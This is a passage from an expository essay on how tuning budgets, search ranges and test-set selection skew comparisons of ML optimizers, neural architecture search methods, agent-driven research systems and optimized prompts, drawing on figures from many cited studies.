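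Cooper and colleagues say that the defence does not establish which algorithm is better. It ensures only consistency, which a researcher can achieve by concluding that Adam is best whatever the logs contain. She is then safe from deception in their sense, because no demon can lead her to the opposite view. Someone also has to decide which ranges are permitted. Cooper and colleagues advise justifying the choice in print and widening each range until performance starts to fall, but they say that what counts as reasonable depends on what the field accepts.

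### Faster than what?

The same problem has large financial consequences in training language models. Most of the computing goes into pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text, so an optimizer that halved the computing needed for this stage would save a lot of money. The usual choice is AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the parameters slightly at every step (weight decay). Many papers have claimed that a new optimizer is 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW.

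In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested claims that new optimizers are faster than AdamW. Several of the papers making these claims had taken their AdamW baseline, including its learning rate of 0.0006, from the published recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. For a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast. A new optimizer that is twice as fast as the old baseline may therefore be no faster than AdamW with a better learning rate.

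One study compared AdamW with ten other optimizers and tuned all eleven in the same way. It varied one hyperparameter at a time over a list of values, holding the rest fixed, and kept a change if it lowered the error by more than 0.003. It repeated the process until no change met that threshold. AdamW had eight hyperparameters to tune. The study ran this full search for six combinations of model size and amount of training data. For six more, it retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had shifted with scale. For the largest models, with 1.2 billion parameters, it extrapolated the best values with a fitted formula.

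If AdamW needs 1.3 times as much text as another optimizer to reach the same error, that optimizer's speed-up is 1.3. No optimizer exceeded 1.4. The best ones, including Muon and SOAP, treat a layer's parameters as a matrix and adjust the whole update together instead of scaling each number separately. Their speed-up was about 1.3 to 1.4 on small models and 1.1 on the largest. At that size, Muon's lower error no longer led to better results on standard benchmarks. The models trained on the most data averaged 66.98% with Muon and 67.15% with AdamW. Among earlier papers, the one that introduced SOAP had come closest to these figures, claiming a speed-up of 1.4, and it was one of the few in which the baseline was tuned separately.

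Giving every optimizer the same settings doesn't make a comparison fair. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW but about 0.6 for Lion, a fairly similar method, so a shared value handicaps one of them. Small tuning errors can also reverse a ranking. At twice its best learning rate, SOAP lost its lead over the optimizer Mars. The ranking also depended on the amount of training data. Muon was best with up to four times the usual amount of text for a model's size, but SOAP and Kron, another matrix method, overtook it at eight times.

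Careful tuning did not produce agreement either. In a benchmark from the same year, Semenov and colleagues found that Mars and AdEMAMix, two methods that average gradients to reduce noise, beat Muon. Wen and colleagues think the main reason is batch size, the amount of text behind each update. Semenov's most thoroughly tuned runs used at most 100,000 tokens (word fragments) per update and Wen's used at least 400,000, probably because the two teams had different hardware. Small batches give noisy gradients, which favours methods that reduce noise. If this explanation is right, the available hardware helped set the range each team searched, and that range helped decide which method won.

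### When nobody can afford to tune

Tuning large models directly takes too much compute, so researchers tune small ones and use a rule to adjust the settings for larger ones. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) soon challenged the finding that Muon's advantage shrinks with model size, arguing in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that poor rules probably explain much of the disagreement. They tuned AdamW, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo on a model with 190 million parameters. For larger models, they adjusted each layer's learning rate by a formula derived separately for each optimizer and made weight decay inversely proportional to the network's width. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo then kept a speed-up of about 1.4 times over AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. When the researchers gave Muon a rule that works well for AdamW, its speed-up on the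 largest model fell below 1.1.

In this case, the new method was the under-tuned one. A slightly wrong rule can do so much damage because error falls very slowly as computing grows. By the estimate that Qiu and colleagues use, a 2% difference in error corresponds to a 40% difference in computing, so a small mistake in the settings can cancel a 1.4-fold speed-up. Wen's team had checked their extrapolation with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, but only for AdamW. Qiu's team checked all four optimizers on larger models by doubling and halving the learning rate and weight decay, and found no improvement.

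*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, June 2026) follows up the 2025 benchmark, with the same first author but a partly different team. It again found that Muon with ordinary weight decay is only about 10% faster than AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters. The team then replaced weight decay with Hyperball, a rule that keeps the overall size of each weight matrix and each update constant. With Hyperball, Muon was 20–30% faster, and the gain grew with longer training. Muon's shrinking advantage therefore seems to depend on combining it with weight decay, and the earlier benchmark did not include Hyperball.

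The largest comparison, at 8 billion parameters, also favoured Muon with Hyperball, but it used hand-picked settings for both optimizers. This makes it weaker evidence than the smaller experiments, although its models are closer in size to those that companies train.

### What should be equal?

One way to tune two methods equally is to give each the same number of trials. Suppose a quarter of one method's search range is good and only a sixteenth of the other's. Ten random trials each will find a good setting 94% of the time for the first method but only 48% of the time for the second. Whether this makes the comparison unfair depends on the question it is meant to answer. For someone who can run only ten trials, being easy to tune is an advantage.

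Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *When Does Muon Actually Win?* They tried 23 candidate settings each for AdamW and Muon on two small language models and two small image models. With the selected settings, Muon had the lower test error in all 20 paired runs on the same data. They then calculated that with only one candidate, picked at random, Muon's result would be on average 13.7% worse than its best, and AdamW's 7.5% worse. With ten candidates, the gaps shrank to 0.7% for Muon and 0.1% for AdamW. Muon's lead on the language models was only 3–4% by the same measure, so someone who can try only one setting might do better with AdamW.

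The winner also depended on whether the methods were compared at equal data or equal training time. Muon's updates take more computation, and in the basic implementation they used more than half of the training time. At equal time, AdamW led by 3–7% on the language models, while Muon still led by about 20% on images. Akhtar and colleagues warn against applying the timing results to large models, where better implementations make the extra time much smaller.

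Another approach is to change only the optimizer. *Muon in Vision Transformers* (2026) replaces AdamW with Muon in an existing image-training recipe and keeps its other settings, on the grounds that any difference must then come from the optimizer. But the recipe was developed with AdamW, so the paper treats its results as a lower bound on what Muon can do. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) has useful names for the two questions involved: how good each method's best result is with a comparable search budget ("native tuning"), and how well a method does when a published rule supplies its settings ("transfer tuning").

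AlgoPerf, a public benchmark for optimizers, avoids part of the problem by treating the settings as part of the entry. In its self-tuning contest, each entrant submits one fixed configuration. The organisers run it on nine tasks, from translation to medical imaging, and time how long it takes to reach a target score on each. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*. A variant of AdamW that needs no learning-rate schedule came first among 13 entries. An entry submitted under the name AdEMAMix came second, with settings that made it, in effect, "a very well-tuned AdamW". The score still doesn't count the work entrants did beforehand to find their configurations. The ranking also depends on the targets. Muon came sixth, but it came first when Kasimbeg and colleagues made every target 12% easier.

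No study can search every combination of settings. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimizers for language models, lists nine things to tune for a strong AdamW baseline, and trying just three values for each would make a grid of 19,683 points. Researchers can at least report how much they searched. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026), a comparison on models that generate data by removing noise, reports its whole search budget. The researchers ran 50 or 100 trials per optimizer, depending on the task, using shortened training runs. They then retrained each winning configuration in full with three new runs, which removes most of the selection bias.

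Researchers can also measure how much a setting they didn't search might have mattered. Muon normally leaves some parameters to AdamW, which gives it a second learning rate. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) set this second rate to AdamW's own best value instead of searching for it, then tested other values on a model with 60 million parameters. The choice changed the error by at most 0.021 nats (a unit of prediction error), while Muon's lead over AdamW was between 0.03 and 0.20 nats, so none of the values tested would have reversed the ranking at that size.

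A check like this takes far less computation than a full search, and it directly addresses the demon's question for one hyperparameter. But it covers only the values tried, here from half to 2.8 times the chosen rate. Cooper and colleagues had raised epsilon by at least eighteen orders of magnitude to close Adam's gap on VGG16.

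## Whether architecture search finds good designs or starts with them

In the optimizer comparisons, the choice of search range changed which method won. In architecture search, the range can also make the search method look better than it is. If people fill the range with good networks, any method will return a good one, even random selection. A strong result may be due to the search method, the design of the range, or the training recipe (the optimizer, training length and other settings that every candidate shares).

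### What people decide before the search starts

In *Neural Architecture Search*, White, Safari and colleagues (2022) survey a field that had produced over 1,000 papers in two years. They divide architecture search into the same three parts as prompt search: the range (which they call the search space), a search strategy, and performance estimation, which often uses a method that takes less compute than full training.

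The most popular search spaces consist of cells, small networks that are used once or repeated within a fixed outer design. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) describes a search space for predicting text in which each cell has eight nodes. Each node takes its input from one earlier node, or from the cell's own input, and applies one of four simple functions. The fifth node, for example, has five possible inputs and four functions, so 20 options. Multiplying the options for all eight nodes gives 8! × 4⁸, or about 2.6 billion cells. Before the search began, people had already chosen the number of nodes, the four functions, the network around the cell and the recipe for training it.

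Nobody can train billions of networks, so how a search scores them also matters. Fully training each architecture on this text benchmark took half a day on one graphics processor. Early stopping, which trains many candidates briefly and continues with only the best quarter each time, cut the average to nine minutes. Weight sharing, which uses one set of parameters for all the candidates, took about 12 seconds each. Faster scoring can mislead. When Li and Talwalkar trained four image networks, the one that led after 100 passes through the data came last after 600.

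### Random search catches up

Two of the leading methods at the time were ENAS, which trains a second network to propose architectures, and DARTS, which runs all the possible operations in a cell at once, adjusts the weight on each and keeps the strongest. Both had beaten random baselines, but the baselines were weak. On the text benchmark, the ENAS team had evaluated only one random architecture and the DARTS team only eight.

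Li and Talwalkar gave random search with early stopping about as much computing as DARTS, enough to try over 300 cells. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Random search reached 56.4, compared with 59.4 for the earlier random baseline, 55.7 for DARTS and a published 56.3 for ENAS. This reduced DARTS's lead over random search from 3.7 to 0.7. Random search with weight sharing did better than DARTS, at 55.5, but a repeat with new seeds gave 56.5. The two runs of the same method therefore differed by more than DARTS and random search did. Li and Talwalkar had also adjusted the weight-sharing version step by step until it reached the best published result, so the 55.5 partly reflects tuning.

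On the CIFAR-10 images, DARTS did slightly better than random search with early stopping, with an average error of 2.76% against 3.03%. Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 papers that had introduced new search methods at major conferences since 2018, and none provided everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, used an even simpler baseline, the average result of random networks rather than the best of them. They ran eight search methods on five image datasets and compared each method's networks with this average, drawing the random networks from the same range and training them with the same recipe. The searched networks were worse than the average in 13 of the 40 comparisons and more than 1% better in only seven. The results ran from 3.44% worse to 2.87% better. One method, PDARTS, beat the average on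 all five datasets.

The training recipe affected accuracy more than the search did. On CIFAR-10, the best gain from searching was 0.69 percentage points, while the most elaborate recipe beat the simplest by over 3 points on the same eight random architectures. The elaborate recipe also widened the networks, which could count as a change of architecture. With that recipe, the best of the eight reached 98.15%, only 0.25 points below the best published result. Replacing the cell's operations with a deliberately cruder set lowered average accuracy by 0.18 points. Yang and colleagues therefore credit the hand-designed outer structure more than the choices left to the search.

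### Strong evidence about the range, weak evidence about the winner

Yang and colleagues also fully trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS search space. The accuracies averaged 97.03%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%. The researchers separately trained 32 architectures twice, with different seeds. Switching seeds changed accuracy by 0.13 points on average and by up to 0.39, and it reversed the order of about a quarter of all pairs of architectures.

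These numbers give a rough estimate of how much of the best architecture's lead was luck. If luck from the seed is roughly normal, an average difference of 0.13 points between two runs implies a standard deviation of about 0.115 points for one run. Seed luck then accounts for a quarter of the variance among the 214 architectures. By the formula for a winner's lead, about three-quarters of the 0.53-point gap between the best architecture and the average, or 0.4 points, is real. Accounting for luck in the choice of test images would lower this estimate a little. So the architectures differed, but by much less than the recipes.

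A search can give strong evidence that a range of designs is good but only weak evidence that its winner is the best of them. Here, all 214 runs help estimate the range's average score, which has a standard error of about 0.016 points for this recipe and test set. Only one run measured the winner, and a different seed could have changed its score by several tenths of a point. Almost any network from this range will do for someone who wants to build an image classifier, but learning which cell design is better requires retraining the leading candidates.

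### When the range is less forgiving

These results come from search spaces that experts had built around networks already known to work. White and colleagues call the search space perhaps the most essential ingredient of architecture search, and they describe a trade-off in its design. Good networks are easy to find in a small space with many hand-picked decisions, while a large space built from basic operations takes longer to search but may contain something new. They also say that automated search has outdone the best human designs on many tasks, so the 2019 results are not conclusive evidence against it.

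The obvious reply to the 2019 papers is that random search should do much worse in a large, unfiltered range of designs. Figures in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) support this. One range it compares, einspace, uses a grammar to build networks from basic operations. After 1,000 trials there, random search had 69.1% error on CIFARTile, a task with four possible answers about grids of small photographs, where guessing gives 75% error. Evolution, which repeatedly alters the better networks found so far, reached 39.4% in 500 trials. On a task called Language, random search had 13.0% error and evolution had 3.2%. Random search was slightly ahead on a chess task.

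Evolution had a head start, however, because it began with ResNet-18, a well-known network designed by people. Without any search, ResNet-18 had errors of 55.9% on CIFARTile and 7.8% on Language, which were lower than those of the best networks from 1,000 random trials. Evolution then improved on ResNet-18 by a large margin, so both the starting design and the search contributed here.

In Jeong and colleagues' own system, AgentNAS, a language model designs a starting network and builds a range of variations around it, which a conventional algorithm then searches. Here random search did about as well as evolution, with each doing better on three of six tasks. Random search's error on CIFARTile was 11.3%, far below the 69.1% in the einspace range, but the starting network had already reached 11.2%.

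Over ten repetitions of the whole process, searching from the starting design reliably improved results on three of the six tasks. On Spherical, an image task, the average gain was 2.2 points, so the 6.4-point gain from the single run in the main results overstated the search's average benefit nearly threefold.

The recipe also mattered less in this wider setting. Jeong and colleagues took the language model's first network for CIFARTile and tuned only its recipe for 160 trials, which lowered the error from 69.6% to 57.2%. Searching over both architecture and recipe for 160 trials lowered it to 11.2%. The finding that recipes matter more than architectures thus holds for ranges where all the architectures are similar and good, but there is no reason to expect it in ranges that contain many poor ones.

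### Which comparison supports which claim

Lindauer and Hutter distinguish random search, which compares several randomly drawn architectures and returns the one that scores best, from random sampling, which draws one architecture and returns it. If a method beats random sampling, that is evidence that choosing among candidates helps. To credit the method's particular way of choosing, it must also beat random search with the same amount of compute and the same way of scoring.

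| Credit goes to | Keep the same | Compare |
|---|---|---|
| The search method | Range, recipe, starting designs, budget and scoring | Winners of several full searches with winners of several random searches |
| The range | Recipe and number of trials | Random architectures from one range with random architectures from another |
| The starting design | Range, recipe, method and budget | Searches that begin with the design and searches that begin at random |
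| The recipe | Architectures | The same architectures trained with each recipe |
| The winning design | Recipe and amount of training | The winner and other good candidates, retrained with new seeds and tested on fresh data |

The best network from the einspace search had an error of 37.2% on CIFARTile. When Jeong and colleagues trained the AgentNAS network with the einspace recipe, its error was 18.0%, and with its own recipe it was 8.5%. If the architecture is changed first, as here, it accounts for 19.2 points of the improvement and the recipe for 9.5. Changing the recipe first might give a different split, because a recipe can suit one network better than another.

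### AI agents as searchers

AI agents now search beyond a list of settings, because a language model can write new code for each trial. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is the best-known system of this kind. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) describes how it keeps a population of programs, asks language models for changes, scores the results and uses the best programs to produce the next generation.

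In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) asked how much the evolution adds. AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so they tested ShinkaEvolve, a similar open system, on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem. When they asked a language model for many independent programs and kept the best one, the result matched or beat ShinkaEvolve's on four of the nine problems. When they instead showed the model some of its earlier working programs, chosen at random regardless of quality, the result matched or beat ShinkaEvolve's on six. They ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so the exact counts are uncertain.

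Changing the range had a much larger effect. For one problem, AlphaEvolve and all the tested methods improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then restated the problem so that the programs could search a wider class of functions, and every method they tested reached 0.3482. The researchers' change to the problem improved the bound about 20 times as much as the search had. Expert advice in the prompt mattered too. ShinkaEvolve matched its published result for packing circles into a square in all three runs with its usual hints, but in only one of three without most of them.

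The simple methods did not match AlphaEvolve on every problem. In the problem of how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 and the baselines reached only 438, though AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget and more expert guidance. A computer can check a mathematical arrangement like this exactly, so it doesn't need to be tested on fresh data. It remains a discovery even if nobody knows whether the search method was responsible for it.

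### Two searches for language-model architectures

A new neural network has no such proof, so its gain has to hold up on other tests. AI agents ran two searches for better forms of linear attention, which lets a language model keep a fixed-size memory of earlier text instead of comparing each word with every word before it.

In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran 1,773 experiments with a system called ASI-ARCH, using models of 20 million parameters. The baseline was DeltaNet, a human design. They then scaled five finalists to 1.3 billion parameters. The best beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.97 points over 14 tests, while Mamba2, another human design, beat DeltaNet by 0.34.

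The finalists still beat DeltaNet at the larger size, but most of their lead came from tests that the search had already used. The best finalist led DeltaNet by 1.52 points on those eight tests and by 0.25 on six new ones. Across all five finalists, the average lead was 0.77 points on the old tests and 0.29 on the new ones. Selection bias may not explain the whole drop, because Mamba2, which this search did not select, also fell from 0.71 points ahead of DeltaNet to 0.13 behind. The new tests may respond less to architectural changes of this kind. The finalists also trained 18–32% more slowly than DeltaNet, so their lead would be smaller, and might disappear, at equal training time.

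The experiment provides weaker evidence about how much the search method contributed. About 1,350 of the 1,773 candidates passed the system's filters and beat DeltaNet at the small size, which suggests that good candidates were common among the proposals. Xu and colleagues compared ASI-ARCH with OpenEvolve, an open system modelled on AlphaEvolve, giving each 120 attempts with the same language model. ASI-ARCH lowered the training error by 6.4% and OpenEvolve by 0.9%. But ASI-ARCH produced about 45 usable designs and OpenEvolve about 10, and ASI-ARCH also drew on notes from around 100 human papers. A language model classified half of the ideas in ASI-ARCH's designs as coming from those notes and a tenth as original.

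In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) used far fewer trials. Sixteen AI agents with different scientific backgrounds, all running on GPT-6 Astra, evaluated 63 candidates with 150 million parameters each. The baseline was GDN2, a 2026 descendant of DeltaNet. The winner, CFDN, adds a second, simpler memory to GDN2 and updates it before the original memory.

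| CFDN's lead over GDN2, in points | During the search | Full tests, same size | Full tests, 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions | +0.15 | −0.31 | +1.88 |
| Finding planted facts in a text | +21.1 | +4.0 | +0.4 |

The 21-point lead came from a simplified test that did not require the model to write out its answer, so part of the drop is due to the change of test. At the larger size, CFDN also predicted text better than GDN2 and did better on six realistic retrieval tasks that the search had not used. The design seems to be a real improvement over GDN2, although the search scores did not predict well where the improvement would appear. On common-sense questions, GDN2 scored lower than GDN, an older related design, and CFDN beat GDN by 0.8 points.

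Liu and colleagues also tested their way of organising the agents. On a combined score where GDN2 is zero, the full team's best design reached 1.04. Teams without scientific backgrounds, private memories or adaptive selection of researchers reached between 0.54 and 0.76. Liu and colleagues ran only one search for each arrangement, and they did not compare the full team with the same model making 80 independent proposals.

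### Agents that tune and agents that choose the range

Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* has an agent repeatedly edit the training code of a small language model to reduce its error. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) took 14 settings from that code and ran each of nine methods for 24 hours on each of three seeds. Most methods completed around 300 trials or more. Random search lowered the error from 0.991 bits per byte to 0.9873, and TPE, a standard model-guided method, lowered it to 0.9768. An agent restricted to the same 14 settings reached 0.9904, worse than random search. When the same agent could rewrite the code freely, it reached 0.9814, and an agent using the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.9770.

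The agent thus gained more from being free to change the range than from its choices within a fixed range. Random search was a weak baseline here because 56% of its trials ran out of memory, which again shows that how well it compares with other methods depends heavily on the range. All these scores come from the validation data that guided the searches, and stronger models have appeared since.

Li (2026) examines what agents contribute more directly in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, in which two agents ran 10,469 experiments on recognising collisions in dashcam videos. Much of the improvement came from fixing four bugs, so Li analysed the 3,003 experiments after the last fix separately. Architecture explained 94% of the variation in scores. That percentage depends on what the agents tried. All of the 100 best experiments used one video model to prepare the input, and 92 of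 the 100 worst used another, so architecture would have explained less of the variation if the agents had not tried the worse model.

Li then compared the best validation scores after 50 trials, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The agents reached 0.985, and new random draws from the full range reached 0.965. The agents' own experiments, run in random order, reached 0.988. The agents' advantage over random search therefore came from which experiments they chose, and the order they ran them in added nothing measurable. However, the comparison favored the shuffled order, because its first 50 trials could include designs that the agents had thought of only after hundreds of earlier results.

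## Prompts found by search and how far they transfer

A prompt is only text, so anyone can copy the best prompt from a search into another model and check whether it still improves performance. This makes prompts an easy way to test whether a search's result transfers.

The best-known prompt in the field is "Let's think step by step," which Kojima, Gu and colleagues made famous in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022). They put it after each question, let the model write out its reasoning, and then used a second prompt to get the final answer. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, this raised the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 17.7% to 78.7% and that of Google's PaLM from 25.5% to 66.1%. The phrase didn't improve accuracy on common-sense questions, and it didn't help small models.

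Kojima and colleagues also compared 16 phrases on MultiArith, in effect a small search by hand. The nine that encouraged reasoning scored between 45.7% and 78.7%. The seven irrelevant or misleading ones, such as "Abrakadabra!", scored between 9.3% and 18.8%, no better than using no phrase. This is strong evidence that asking for reasoning helped this model with these problems, but weak evidence that the top-scoring phrase, "Let's think step by step", is the best way to ask. The single word "First," scored 77.3%, and on 600 problems a gap of 1.4 points can easily be luck.

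### How a reflective optimizer works

Programs that search for prompts are older than this phrase. Early ones swapped single words or word fragments and kept the changes that raised the score. Later ones had a language model write the candidates. Reflective optimizers also show that model what went wrong with the previous attempt. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe one that starts from a plain prompt and divides its examples into a feedback set and a validation set. It then repeats four steps:

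1. It picks a prompt to improve. For each validation example, it finds the best score that any prompt has reached so far. It keeps the prompts that hold at least one of these records, drops the redundant ones, and draws one at random, favouring those with more records.
2. It runs this prompt on a few feedback examples and collects the model's reasoning, its answers, their scores and any comments from the marking program, such as a compiler's error message.
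3. A language model reads all of this, diagnoses the failures and rewrites the prompt.
4. It runs the new prompt on the same few examples. If the score improves, the new prompt joins the pool and gets a score on the whole validation set. Otherwise the optimizer discards it.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score, so the usual selection bias applies to that score. Choosing prompts to rewrite from all the record holders keeps the search from getting stuck on one good idea. In a comparison on four tasks, GEPA gained 12.4 points this way and only 6.1 when it always rewrote the current best prompt.

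Optimization changes the prompts a great deal. Questions in HotpotQA, one of the tasks, require facts from several documents, so the system searches twice. The starting prompt for the second search was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." The optimized version is about a page long. It explains that the first search usually covers only part of the question, tells the model to look for what is missing, and gives an example about the population of Madeira. With the optimized prompts, GPT-4.1 Mini's score on HotpotQA rose from 38% to 69%.

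Such a prompt consists of rules, some of which apply much more widely than others. In an object-counting task discussed in *TextReg* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a rule to list every item before counting helps with any input, while a rule to count tomatoes as vegetables helps only when tomatoes come up. An optimizer that rewrites its prompt after every few mistakes tends to accumulate narrow rules like the one about tomatoes. Fu and colleagues built a version that filters them out, and on tasks that differed from the training examples it beat TextGrad, an unfiltered optimizer, by up to 11.8%.

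### Politeness and other folklore

Most people get their prompts from advice rather than an optimizer. In *What Makes a Good Natural Language Prompt?*, Do, Dinh and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 150 papers and blogs and found that the evidence for common recommendations, such as being polite, covers models and tasks very unevenly. They say it is unclear whether the recommendations hold generally.

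In *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School tested whether polite wording in a prompt affects a model's accuracy. They gave GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini 198 difficult science questions and asked each question 100 times per prompt. One prompt began with "Please answer the following question" and another with "I order you to answer the following question." Compared with "I order you," "Please" raised GPT-4o's share of correct answers by 61 percentage points on one question and lowered it by 63 on another.

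Across all the questions, the differences almost disappeared. Meincke and colleagues counted how many questions each model got right in at least 51, at least 90, or all 100 of its attempts. Only one of the six comparisons between the two prompts was significant. GPT-4o mini scored about six points higher with "Please" at the 51% threshold.

They did not correct for testing 198 questions separately, and about ten would look significant by luck alone. Luck doesn't explain the largest differences, since 17 of the 20 they list would remain significant after the standard (Bonferroni) correction. But nobody could have predicted which questions would benefit from "Please", so the finding offers no guidance on how to word the next question. Both models are also out of date.

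In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) asked GPT-4o 50 questions in five tones, ten times each. Accuracy rose steadily from 80.8% for very polite prompts to 84.8% for very rude ones, a highly significant difference. Earlier work on older models had found that rude prompts often did worse.

The significance test covered only the variation between repeated runs on the same 50 questions, and a gap of four points is just two questions. To generalise to other questions, we also need to allow for the choice of questions. If a change of prompt alters whether the model is right on a fraction d of the questions, the standard error of the difference over n questions is roughly

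√(d / n).

With d = 0.1 and 50 questions, this is 4.5 points, which is larger than the effect itself. The study therefore shows that rudeness helped GPT-4o on these 50 questions, but gives little reason to expect it to help on another 50.

### Chess puzzles

Chess allows a larger test, because puzzles are plentiful and a program can mark the answers. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran six optimizers, including GEPA, on eight language models in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*. They ran each search three times, starting from the instruction "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." They used 559 puzzles for the search and another 559 for the test, and counted a puzzle as solved only if the model found every move.

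Four of the eight models improved significantly with at least one optimizer. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most, rising 7.57 points from 26.30% to 33.87%. The other three gained about 2 points each, or 10 to 11 more puzzles. Some searches reduced scores. For example, one optimizer, which only adds worked examples to the prompt, lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's score by 8.5 points.

Lesort and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons, but 14 of their 43 comparisons were significant, and chance alone would produce about two. More seriously, their tests, like those of Dobariya and Kumar, account for variation between runs but not for the choice of puzzles. With d = 0.1, the standard error for 559 puzzles is 1.3 points. Flash Lite's gain is far larger than that, but a gain of 2 points could disappear on new puzzles.

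They then took the best prompt for each of seven models and tried it on the other seven. Luna, the eighth model, had no prompt to transfer because no search had beaten its starting prompt. Of the 49 transfers, 31 raised the average score, 16 lowered it and 2 left it unchanged. Flash Lite's prompt, which had produced the largest gain on its own model, lowered the scores of five of the other seven. The prompt from Jev 1.13, one of the weakest models, improved all seven others, by between 0.2 and 3.1 points. With it, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17.6%, above the 16.3% it averaged with the best optimizer run on DeepSeek itself.

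These results probably overstate transfer a little. The researchers chose each prompt for its score on the test puzzles and then measured transfer on the same puzzles. Different models often fail on the same puzzles, so a prompt that happened to raise one model's score on this set may also raise another's.

Lesort and colleagues also tested whether better puzzle-solving led to better play. Three of the improved models played up to ten moves from each of ten positions against the chess program Stockfish, which also rated their moves. The average quality of their moves rose slightly with the optimized prompts, but not significantly. This is weak evidence against transfer, because two of the models' ratings varied widely between runs. With the optimized prompts, DeepSeek was checkmated in 6 of 30 games instead of 9, and Qwen3.8 27B in 9 instead of 14, so a modest real improvement is possible.

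### When transfer works

Other studies found much better transfer. Agrawal and colleagues optimized prompts for Qwen3 8B, a small open model, and used them unchanged with GPT-4.1 Mini. That model's average score over six tasks rose by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts optimized on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. About half of the total gain came from one task, HotpotQA.

Borrowed prompts achieved 28% of the gain from the model's own prompts on the two mathematics tasks and 87% on the other four. The difference suggests that a prompt transfers better when it adds task information that the starting prompt lacked. HotpotQA's one-line starting prompt did not mention that the model was writing a second search query, and any capable model can use that information. A mathematics problem already makes the task clear, and the chess prompt described its task fully from the start, which left less to add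 that would help every model. However, the experiments were not designed to test this explanation, and one of the two mathematics tests has only 30 problems.

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?*, optimized prompts for models that answer questions about images. In their method, a stronger model looks at the images on which the target model failed and turns the recurring mistakes into advice, such as reading a chart's axes, units and legend before comparing values. They also tested prompts made for three other models, unchanged, on Qwen3.5-4B. Averaged over eight benchmarks, these prompts beat one that TextGrad had optimized directly on Qwen3.5-4B by 1.2 to 2.8 points. Part of that lead must come from the better optimizer, since the prompt their method produced for Qwen3.5-4B itself scored higher still, at 75.0% against TextGrad's 70.3%. But advice on how to read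 a chart is clearly not tied to one model.

The wider evidence is mixed. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) reports that prompts optimized for DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 too, but by less, and sometimes did worse than the starting prompt. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), moving prompts among 11 models lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4% on a test of whether one statement follows from another, apparently because each prompt corrected mistakes specific to its original model. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), researchers cut worked examples down to the shortest version that one model could still use, then tested it on five others. The versions made with two of the six models worked on all the other models, but the version made with Qwen2.5 32B worked on none of them.

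### Task, model or test set

When a search finds a prompt that raises accuracy, the prompt may work for the task in general, only for the model used in the search, or only for the test set. The search log would look the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, researchers need to compare the winning prompt with the starting prompt on fresh questions, using the original model and several others.

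| If the finding is about | Original model, fresh questions | Other models, fresh questions |
|---|---|---|
| The task | Gain remains | Gain remains for most |
| The original model | Gain remains | Gain disappears or turns into a loss |
| The test set | Gain disappears | Gain disappears |

The other models must also be tested on new questions, because shared mistakes can complicate these transfers as they do the chess transfers. If d is 0.1, the test needs about 1,000 questions for a 2-point gain to be two standard errors from zero. A claim about the task also needs questions from a second source, since new questions from the same collection share its quirks. Rewording the prompt without changing its content shows whether the advice or the exact wording matters.

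Takada, Okatsu and colleagues (2026) come close to this design in *APO-DD*. Their task is to separate overlapping conversations in a busy chat room. They used a GEPA-style search on Qwen3.5-9B to improve either the instructions or the layout in which the model receives the chat. The best layout raised the average score to 68.7, compared with 57.5 for the best hand-written prompt, and it also scored higher on two other chat collections with the same model. But on another model, Gemma 4 12B, most of the optimized layouts did worse than the original one, so they seem to have suited Qwen in particular.

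The optimized instructions, by contrast, did not reliably help Qwen but improved Gemma's score in all three cases where the search had changed the instructions. Takada and colleagues ran each search only once, so this difference between layout and instructions needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

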